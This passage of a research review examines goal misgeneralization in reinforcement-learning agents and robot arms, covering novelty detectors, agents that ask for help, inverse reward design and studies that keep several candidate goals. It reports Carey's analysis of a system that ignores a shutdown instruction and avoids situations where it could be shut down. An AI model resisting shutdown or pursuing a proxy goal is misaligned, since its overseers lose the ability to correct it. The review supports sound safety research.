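The policy that used raw images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The one that used the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. This was a good strategy because many coins in its training levels were on ledges, and the expert could guide the agent to the right landing.

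Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. Both help policies had the same training but different inputs, and only the one with access to the raw pixels responded to the coin. If they are right, no detector that relies on these features can flag the coin when it comes into view. The classifier that confused dogs with cats had a similar problem, because its features didn't separate the new class from an old one.

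Other explanations are possible, however. The features may represent the coin in a form that is hard to use, and asking for help near ledges may have earned so much reward that there was little left to gain from learning anything more. In that case, the help policy learned a proxy of its own. An earlier layer of the weak agent's network could also represent the coin even if the second-to-last layer doesn't. The percentages in the table aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because steps with and without a visible coin differ in other ways, such as the number of ledges nearby.

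Some evidence also suggests that such agents respond slightly to the coin. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end got a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for getting it by accident. Even a small response would require some information about the coin somewhere in the network. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to detect from each layer's features whether a coin is on the screen. Trinh and colleagues did not run such a test, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

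Both help policies earned far more than every other method, and more than the expert alone. The policy that asked near ledges apparently wasn't responding to the coin, so even a very high score isn't proof that a system has recognised what is new. The theorems on asking for help assume a measure of similarity under which the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. Deep SVDD doesn't seem to have supplied one for the moved coin, whether applied to raw images or to the agent's features.

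### Asking in nineteen environments

Several of the same researchers followed this up with a larger benchmark, YRC-Bench. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask in 19 environments. The agent, which they call a novice, learns its task alone and never meets the expert during training. This time, each question has a price:

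$$r_t(\alpha)=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the ordinary reward and $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step. The second term applies only when the agent asks for help, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. If the expert earns 10 in a typical run of 50 steps, then $\bar R$ is 0.2. At an α of 0.5, each question reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that always asks ends up with about 5. At an α of 1, it ends up with about 0. Danesh and colleagues score each method over a range of α values.

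The researchers also propose a way to set a detector's threshold without seeing the test environment. They train a weakened copy of the novice and let it play the training tasks, with the ordinary novice as its expert. They then use the threshold that works best for this pair with the real novice and expert. The procedure requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do in the test environment. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments, but the researchers had left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weakened novice.

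No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest. Scores based on the novice's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but this comparison may be unfair because the researchers left Deep SVDD at its default settings. In one passage of the appendix, the agent asks when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would mean asking in the most familiar situations. The main text describes the rule correctly, so this may just be a writing error.

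As in the earlier study, Danesh and colleagues trained help policies on the test environments to see what was achievable. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies given raw observations did better than those given only the novice's features or outputs. They infer that an agent trained only to do its task without help doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. This fits Trinh and colleagues' explanation and extends it well beyond one game.

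But YRC-Bench doesn't repeat the moved-coin test, and nobody seems to have published a replication of it. The benchmark includes CoinRun, but the change there is from easy levels to hard ones, which mainly threatens the agent's competence. An agent that doesn't know how to cross a gap may well be unsure of its next move, which the scores could detect, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can be completely sure of its next move.

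One of the benchmark's successes was in LavaGap, where an agent has to get past lava that kills it and the test uses a larger version of the training grid. One output-based score and one version of Deep SVDD came close to the best achievable result. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to a clean separation between confident navigation and uncertainty near the lava. Only the arrangement of the objects is new, but the detector can raise an alarm before the agent is harmed because the agent is uncertain near the lava.

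The results were much worse on five robot-arm tasks in which the test objects had new shapes and colours. None of the methods came near even the weakest help policy trained on the test tasks. The gap was smallest in packing boxes, where the best method scored 0.73 and that weakest policy scored 0.83.

### Changed sensors and changed rules

Most research on novelty detection in reinforcement learning concerns two kinds of change, which *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls sensory and semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly, such as a sensor fault, changes what the agent observes but not the world's dynamics, meaning the probabilities of what follows each action. A semantic anomaly, such as a change in gravity, alters those dynamics.

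A moved coin fits neither definition, because the agent sees the level accurately and the game's physics stay the same. A detector could therefore catch every anomaly of both kinds and still fail to flag the moved coin.

A common type of detector learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that this misses disturbances that persist from one step to the next, such as a smudge on a camera lens. In their tests, the leading detectors failed to identify noise in which each value depended on earlier ones. Their detector, DEXTER, did much better by extracting statistics from a series of observations, and a version that added up its anomaly scores over time detected the noise in fewer steps.

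The newest benchmark measures whether a detector raises an alarm and how long it takes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Each detector was fitted to 30 normal flights. It was then tested on 20 flights for each of nine faults, with the fault introduced at step 166 of a flight of up to 500 steps. The table gives the detector with the best AUROC for each fault and its average delay. Flights without an alarm are counted as a delay of 334 steps, the number remaining after the fault.

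| Fault | Best AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| A stuck engine control | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement exaggerated | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements exaggerated more and more | 0.869 | 326.1 |
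| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The detectors caught most sensor faults immediately but took much longer to catch changed dynamics, partly because the best detector for those changes raised an alarm only when its score exceeded the highest it had given to held-out normal flights. A different detector caught the exaggerated movements, which were 2.2 times their normal size, after about 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899. When Mittag and colleagues made the movements only 15% larger than normal, the AUROC fell to 0.608. For the last fault in the table, the fastest alarm came after 146 steps, from a detector whose AUROC of 0.470 was worse than guessing, so the alarm probably had little to do with the fault.

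One detector had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared steps after the fault with steps before it. This comparison was misleading because the detector's scores also rose late in normal flights. When the researchers compared steps after the fault with the same steps in normal flights, its AUROC was 0.539.

Shuffled readings resemble a moved coin in that each value is familiar and only the combination is new. But a moved coin stays where it is, whereas shuffled readings jump from one step to the next, which a detector can easily pick up from a window of recent readings. Late readings are closer to a moved coin in this respect because they still form a plausible flight, and even the best detector struggled with them.

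When the rules change, an agent may have to suffer the consequences before there is anything to detect. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, train an agent in one of a set of small grid worlds and then change something, such as making a door that used to open with a yellow key need a blue one. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, points out that the agent can't see such changes and has to experience them. In one test, lava that had been harmless became harmful. The first sign of the new rule is the damage from stepping on the lava, so an alarm based on evidence of the change can't go off before that damage.

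Balloch separates detecting a change from characterising it and adapting to it, and argues that adapting requires neither of the other two, because an agent can keep learning from its rewards. In the first NovGrid experiment, a standard agent trained for 500,000 steps before the key changed. It then needed about 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of about 0.8. Adapting this slowly may be acceptable in a simulation, but it can't replace an early warning if every mistake is harmful. The agent also needs correct rewards after deployment, which it may not receive.

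### New objects and the SAIL-ON programme

New objects are the closest match to the unknown classes in open-set recognition. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses an agent that gathers materials and builds a pogo stick in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. It adds 51 types of unfamiliar object, such as jukeboxes and explosives, and two changes that affect the task: fences that block access to trees and a new kind of tree.

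Even in these tests, the novel object is often out of sight. The test episodes with a novelty contain 20,988 images, but novel objects fill at least 1% of the picture in only 3,530 of them, about one in six. Feeney and colleagues found that detectors with the best AUROC could do worse than simpler ones when avoiding false alarms mattered most. Combining the images with a written record of every object in the world, including those outside the agent's view, shortened the time to detection, but an agent relying on a camera wouldn't have such a record.

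A late alarm would do no harm for most of these objects, because the 51 inserted types neither help nor hinder the agent. It plays from the written record and doesn't use the images.

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme covers a wider range of novelties. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists its categories: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. A moved coin would presumably count as a change in relations, since the coin is no longer next to the wall. Within the programme, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, changed the rules of poker, for example by letting a straight beat a flush, while the players kept their old strategies. Some of the changes they tested, in poker and in another game, severely disrupted the players' performance. The players had no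 way to detect the changes, so the experiment measures the harm that a detector would have to prevent.

An independent evaluation of SAIL-ON agents playing Monopoly tested novelty detection and performance together. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes trials of 100 games, in which the evaluators introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest. They used three types of novelty at three levels of difficulty, and the agent's detection rate across these nine settings ranged from 32% to 90%.

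Detecting novelty more often did not always mean coping with it better. Without novelty, the agent won 76% of games. In one of the hard settings, it had a detection rate of 48% and won only 29% of games. In another, it had a detection rate of 32% and won 82%. Some novelties evidently make no difference to an agent's play, or even make the game easier, so an alarm for every novelty would often waste the supervisor's time.

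An agent that detects a novelty late in these trials loses only a few games of Monopoly. SAIL-ON's measures include the average number of instances an agent needs to detect a novelty, which allows for some losses before detection. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which an agent scores 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing it and 0.5 for calling it off after correctly detecting a novelty. This rewards the agent for using a reject option, but it earns the 0.5 only if it stops before causing any casualties on its own side.

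### Familiar objects in new places

Few tests isolate the kind of change that causes goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. NovGrid contains one, GoalLocationChange, which moves the goal from its usual fixed position. The reward still correctly measures the original task, as it does in CoinRun. Balloch and colleagues expected that an agent trained on randomised grids might handle this change without performing much worse. But their experiment tested a change to the key instead, and the original NovGrid had no metric for whether an agent detects a change.

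*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) used entropy to detect novelty in CoinRun four years before Trinh and colleagues did. Its agents trained on only four levels. Any other level counted as novel, but the coin was still at the far right. This tested whether a policy's entropy is higher in an unfamiliar landscape. Success wouldn't show whether entropy also responds to a moved coin, and in Trinh and colleagues' experiment entropy didn't respond to one.

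Some systems that detect an unfamiliar situation train a new policy instead of asking for help. *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (Erden, Gasmi and Faltings, 2025) describes a system that trains a policy and an autoencoder for each environment. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. If every stored autoencoder reconstructs the new images badly, the system treats the environment as new and trains another policy. The test environments were clearly distinct tasks, such as different Atari games. The system checks only at the start of each episode, when a moved coin might not yet be on the screen.

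Detectors based on a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, may have a better chance. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses the mismatch between predicted and observed states as a novelty score, and reports better results than with older detectors in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated control tasks. A CoinRun policy can ignore the coin and still earn every reward in training, but a world model has to predict the whole screen, so it makes an error if it leaves the coin out. If it has learned that coins stand next to the end wall, its prediction error should rise as soon as a coin halfway along the level comes into view, before the agent runs past. The coin is only a few pixels wide, though, so the error might be too small to trigger an alarm. Nobody seems to have tried this on CoinRun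 with a moved coin.

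## Experiments with agents that keep several candidate goals

All of these detectors monitor what the agent observes. Even a perfect one would only identify a level as unfamiliar, and the agent would still need to know what to do there. Some researchers have worked on the agent's goals instead. Because a training record can fit several goals, they build systems that keep more than one until further evidence distinguishes between them.

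### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect any other terrain, so her reward includes no penalty for lava. A robot that maximises this reward literally may take a shortcut through lava.

"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, but only for the environments the engineer had in mind. On maps without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the engineer's choice between them gives no information about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

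The engineer misspecified the reward, whereas the CoinRun reward is correct. But the same reasoning applies to CoinRun if the rewards collected in training take the place of the written reward, because those rewards fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

Write $\tilde w$ for the weights in the written reward, $\tilde M$ for the environment it was written for, and $w$ for the weights in a candidate for the intended reward. The probability of the candidate is

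$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that the written reward produces in $\tilde M$, for example by the number of dirt and grass squares the robot crosses. The product $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is the score of that behaviour under the candidate, and β sets how good the engineer is at choosing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

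Suppose the engineer's map has a dirt path of 6 squares and a grass shortcut of 4. Her reward is −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt path, for −6 instead of −8. Suppose also that she could have written one other reward, which would have sent the robot across the grass, and that β is 1. With three equally likely candidates for what she intended, the results are:

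| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability after inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is terrible | −1 | −2 | −10 | 0.47 |
| Lava is wonderful | −1 | −2 | +10 | 0.47 |
| Grass is as good as dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.06 |

The last candidate loses probability because an engineer who valued grass as much as dirt would probably have chosen the other reward. The other two candidates remain equally probable because nothing on her map distinguishes them.

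On a new map, the direct route crosses 3 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, and a detour crosses 8 squares of dirt. A planner that maximises expected reward takes the direct route, because lava is worth zero on average, so the route scores −3 and the detour −8. A planner that scores each route under its worst candidate goal takes the detour, because the direct route then scores −13 and the detour still scores −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because averaging over the candidates discards the uncertainty that the inference produced.

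The result depends on how extreme the candidate rewards are. If the candidate rewards for lava were −4 and +4, the direct route would score −7 at worst and the planner would cross the lava. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. One option is to compare every plan with staying at the start, but then the robot tends to stay put when it knows little about the reward.

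### The lava tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the inference and planned for the worst case entered the lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

One version of the test closely resembles CoinRun. The robot had two sensors that agreed about every type of terrain in training, so a reward based on either sensor would have worked. The test maps contained squares that registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to these squares if the written reward relied on the sensor that registered them as the target. The cautious robot went to the square that registered as the target on both sensors. It handled a new combination of familiar readings without having to detect that anything was new.

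In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the written reward was a function of those measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the label. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square as the target. A closed-set classifier can therefore undo much of the benefit of keeping several candidate goals.

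Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot avoiding all terrain of unknown value would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expect the method to require follow-up questions to the designer.

### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

The paper *CoinRun* applies the idea of keeping several candidate rewards to levels where the coin has been moved. Its agent uses ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). The agent first trains in levels with the coin at the end, where it learns which situations earn reward. It then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It moves mainly right and stores images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compares these images with the training record and produces two hypotheses, that the reward is for reaching the right-hand end and that it is for getting the coin.

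The researchers tried two ways of using the two hypotheses. A "prudent" agent maximised their average. For the other agent, a person looked at an image typical of a high score under each hypothesis and chose the right hypothesis. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using that hypothesis as its reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 further levels.

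| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Averaging can work here because an agent that has reached the end can often go back for the coin. It would work less well if pursuing one goal ruled out the other.

The comparison favours ACE because the standard agent never saw a level with a moved coin. Some of the gain could come from extra practice in the test levels, which no control agent received. But that practice lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with the standard agent's 200 million. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back and got the coin. The change of goal therefore seems real, although the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the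 coins.

The unlabelled levels matter because the two hypotheses give different answers in some of the situations they contain. Designers who can collect such levels could also vary the coin's position in ordinary training, if they can supply rewards for those levels. ACE's advantage is that it replaces those rewards with a single human choice. But the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds the right pair of hypotheses.

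### Classifiers that agree in training and disagree elsewhere

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does something similar for classifiers. In its example, every cow in the training pictures is on grass and every camel is on sand, so a classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both get every picture right. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is wanted, but ordinary training produces only one, so there is no alternative to choose.

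Their network has several outputs, or heads, that share most of their processing. Each head $f_i$ learns to label the training pictures correctly, while a penalty pushes the heads apart on unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Training minimises

$$E+\lambda_1 I+\lambda_2 B$$

Here *E* is the heads' total error on the training pictures, and *B* is a penalty that discourages a head from giving every new picture the same label. *I* is the mutual information between two heads, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, summed over all pairs. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties.

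Rewarding disagreement isn't enough, because a head could reverse another head's answers while relying on the same feature. Suppose the new pictures show cows and camels equally often on grass and sand. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background agree on half of the pictures, and neither head's answer helps to predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. If two heads always agree or always disagree, their mutual information is 0.69 nats.

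Once the heads differ, the method finds the pictures on which their predictions differ most, a person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head with the most correct predictions. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in training was on water and every landbird was on land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. With two heads and 16 labels, their method reached 82.4%. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%.

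Asking for labels therefore helped little when both candidates relied on the background. Agents that ask for help when several copies of a policy disagree could have the same problem. Copies with the same biases may all learn to run to the end of the level. They would then agree even as they passed the coin, so the agent would not ask for help.

Sometimes a person can choose a head without new labels. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the two always matched in training. A heat map showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Anyone who knew that the photograph mattered could pick the right head by looking at the heat map for a training image.

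Like ACE, the method needs unlabelled examples in which the features appear separately. It could not distinguish cows from grass if every new picture also showed cows on grass.

### A language model that supplies the distinction

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, to correct the maze agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese. The agent doesn't keep several goals itself. The language model looks for other goals that the training could have taught it, in four steps:

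1. Train the agent with the ordinary reward for 50 million steps, in mazes where the cheese is always in a region around the upper right corner.
2. Show GPT-4 samples of the agent's behaviour and ask how its goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the confusion between the cheese and its location.
3. Run the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and have GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever run came second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders.
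4. Train a reward model on these choices, then use it as the agent's reward for another 25 million steps in the original mazes.

The agent got the cheese in unfamiliar places more often than an ordinary agent for seven sizes of the training region, and about equally often for three others. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese and the corner are practically the same place. This makes sense because the last stage of training used the original mazes, and if going to the corner always leads to the cheese, even a perfect reward model has no bad behaviour to penalise.

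GPT-4 helped even though it was bad at solving mazes. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but solved only 10% of mazes itself, all of them needing three moves or fewer. This is encouraging for supervising agents that are more capable than their supervisors. But the researchers' prompt told GPT-4 that the goal was the cheese, so the experiment shows that a language model can pass on a distinction people have already made, not that it can work out what they intended.

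### When the candidate goals disagree

Keeping several candidate goals is useful only if the agent acts sensibly when they require different actions. As in the corridor, the agent can safely act while the goals require the same move. In a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, they require the same moves until the agent reaches the coin.

At the coin, it has to choose. Suppose that touching the coin ends the level, that an agent which runs past cannot return, and that asking a person costs 0.1 and always gets the right answer. Each choice then has the following value:

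| Choice | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end | Expected value, goals equally likely | Expected value, "end" 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Run to the end | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An agent that maximises expected reward asks for help when it considers the goals equally likely, but runs past the coin when it is 95% sure of the wrong goal. An agent that plans for the worst case asks in both cases, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does if it considers both goals. The worst-case rule is therefore safer when the probabilities are unreliable, but it makes the agent ask more often.

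The agent also needs a reason to ask. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an agent is likely to defer to humans when appropriate if it is uncertain about its goal and believes that the humans know what that goal is. The CoinRun policy does not represent its own uncertainty and meets neither condition.

If nobody is available to ask, avoiding situations where the candidate goals disagree can work, as it did with the lava. But the agent needs an acceptable alternative, and in CoinRun, standing still earns nothing under either goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that will learn its true reward only later. The best policy balances expected reward now against the ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. An agent on a ledge that it couldn't climb back onto would have a reason to stay there until it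 learned which goal was right.

An agent can also reject some goals outright. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) tested this with planning agents that generate their own intermediate targets. In their main test environment, an agent must collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. About 3% of one agent's targets were impossible states, and about 5% were states it could no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up. A separate network learned to estimate how many steps each target would take and to flag those the agent could never reach. With this network, the agents followed fewer impossible plans and did better on new maps.

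These tests don't measure whether the agent pursues the goal its designers intended. Zhao says in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the work was not based on the distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization.

### The intended goal may not be on the list

An agent that chooses among candidate goals makes its own closed-world assumption, which is that the intended goal is one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the candidates include the true reward or something close to it. For example, if a robot described terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express what the engineer wants.

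The closed-world assumption remains common. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) infers an observed agent's goal by learning one policy for each candidate goal and choosing the policy that best matches the agent's behaviour. This works much better than an older method when the agent has habits, such as preferring a route through a park. But *GRAIL* always returns a goal from a fixed list, so if someone is walking to the dentist and the list contains only the grocery and the office, it will return one of those.

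A mistake in the list can also stop an agent from deferring. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that is uncertain about a human's reward and has a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of that reward. The faulty version ignores an instruction to shut down because, under its model, continuing is better whatever the human wants. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the most any game can earn is 2. If the system is built to obey the instruction regardless of its beliefs, the human can achieve an expected reward of 0.9. Even then, the faulty system may avoid situations in which it can be shut down.

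Can a system detect that the right goal is missing? Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that robots usually consider which hypothesis is correct and never whether any of them is. They add a confidence score that is low when no hypothesis explains a person's behaviour well. When a person pushes a robot arm to correct it, the estimate is

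$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^{*}\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the person's push, and $u_H^{*}$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot represents. The constant *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets the penalty on effort. Suppose *k* is 7, λ is 1 and the person's push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, the score is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 3, most of the person's effort had no effect on those features, and the score falls to 0.5.

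In one example, the robot's candidate goals involved only the cup's distance from the table, and a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright. A standard method wrongly treated the pushes as corrections to the distance and produced an oscillating path. With the confidence score, which acts as a reject option for goals, the robot largely ignored pushes it couldn't explain and kept its previous estimate. It didn't learn to hold the cup upright, but it avoided learning something false.

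Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes less useful as the list of hypotheses grows, because a rich enough list can explain almost any single push. Shortening the list would make an omission easier to notice, but a short list is likely to leave out the intended goal. They suggest that much more human input could help, since each push might fit some hypothesis but no single hypothesis would fit them all.

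Goal misgeneralization is a harder problem for this kind of test. Suppose an agent's list for CoinRun contains "reach the end" but not "reach the coin". The listed goal explains every reward in training, so the score would be high. The score could fall only after the coin had moved and somebody had pushed the agent back towards it.

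## Evidence from robots, language-model agents and deployed systems

The CoinRun and maze agents each learned one small game from scratch, so their failures might reflect how little they had seen. Robots and language-model agents usually start from models trained on very large amounts of text and images. If broad training were enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, these systems should cope when a familiar object moves or a familiar request changes. The most careful tests of this use robot arms.

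### Robot arms that return to the usual place

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on captioned pictures, then train it to copy an expert's demonstrations. The demonstrations are correct, as the CoinRun reward was, but they can fit more than one goal. If the soup is always in the same spot on the table, "reach for the soup" and "reach for that spot" require the same movement.

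The most widely used benchmark for robot-control models, a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, tests them on their training tasks with only tiny shifts in where the objects start, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. They built a version that moves the objects, changes their appearance, rewords the instruction or asks for a different task. With the objects in new places, the success rates of two leading models, OpenVLA and π0, fell from between 82% and 99% to practically zero. A newer model, π0.5, averaged between 8% and 38%, depending on the group of tasks, but its results varied widely within a group. In one group of ten tasks, it succeeded at least 88% of the time on four and never on the other six.

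In one test, the researchers asked for the salad dressing but put a can of soup in its place. The arm made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. It also made the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, later reported a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code. In tests meant to give the robot a new instruction, the code gave it the old one but graded it on the new task. The near-zero scores from those tests therefore don't show whether robots follow instructions. The tests with moved objects are unaffected because they keep the original instruction. Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and ran 500 trials per setting with π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. The table gives the success rates.

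| Group of tasks | π0.5: as trained | π0.5: objects swapped | π0.5: new request | GR00T: as trained | GR00T: objects swapped | GR00T: new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| Object | 98.6% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 34.2% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Long | 91.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

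The new requests were feasible. In the Object group, a simple script given the location of every object completed 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 completed 11%.

Chen and colleagues classified what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions, to check whether a low success rate meant that the arms had lost their skill. In 69% of the trials, the arm carried out a familiar task, usually the one that originally went with the scene. In 27%, it did what the change required or came close, and it failed to do anything coherent in only 4%. Excluding two kinds of change that a familiar movement could still satisfy raises the 69% to 87%.

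In nine of these trials, the researchers put another object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 centimetres. Each time, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position. The arm was therefore using visual input to adjust its movements, which fits goal misgeneralization much better than a loss of capability.

### One instruction, one movement

Chen and colleagues describe the failure with an idealised model in which an instruction works like a key. Given an instruction $\ell$, the robot selects the trained task whose instruction $\ell_j$ is most similar:

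$$k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\; d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here *f* turns an instruction into a list of numbers and *d* measures the distance between two such lists. Chen and colleagues offer this as a model of robots, but it is also a closed-set classifier whose classes are the trained tasks, with no class for "none of these". In one set of 30 trials that changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 carried out some other task from its training 21 times.

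Underspecification explains how a robot could learn such a rule. If nearly every demonstration of an instruction shows the same movement, a robot that links the instruction to that movement fits the data as well as one that finds the object. For some demonstrations, the robot doesn't even need the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions.

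*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that robots rely on the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't reveal the task. The researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, with blank instructions. It succeeded in 83% to 98% of trials in three of the LIBERO benchmark's four task groups. In the fourth, where all ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded in only 10%. When the researchers requested a different task in a familiar scene, the model completed the requested task 0.4% of the time and the task it had learned for that scene 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, another robot model, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

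*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found that adding distracting objects barely hurt several of them, while moving the target hurt them much more. A detector of unfamiliar objects would be little help with these failures. Robots have since become more robust on this benchmark, which also varies the lighting, the camera angle and other conditions. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported a success rate of 87.8% across all the benchmark's changes, but acknowledged that its method doesn't by itself solve large rearrangements of a scene.

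### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

When a robot arm returns to an object's usual place after the object has been moved, it may have failed to find the object, or it may have found it and gone to the usual place anyway. Trinh and colleagues could not determine whether the CoinRun agent had failed to find the coin or had found it and gone elsewhere. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to determining which explanation applies to π0.5.

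The first experiment compared six models on two tests. The first test moved the requested object, and the second left the scene unchanged but requested a different object in it. On the second test, three models ignored the new request and went to the place the scene's original task called for. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training on that object. The first test could not have distinguished these two proxies, because both lead to the same spot there.

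Zhang and colleagues then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a network's input affects the processing of another. When they moved a wine bottle, the attention from the word for the bottle shifted to its new position in π0.5, but not in π0. Yet π0.5 still usually reached for where the bottle had been.

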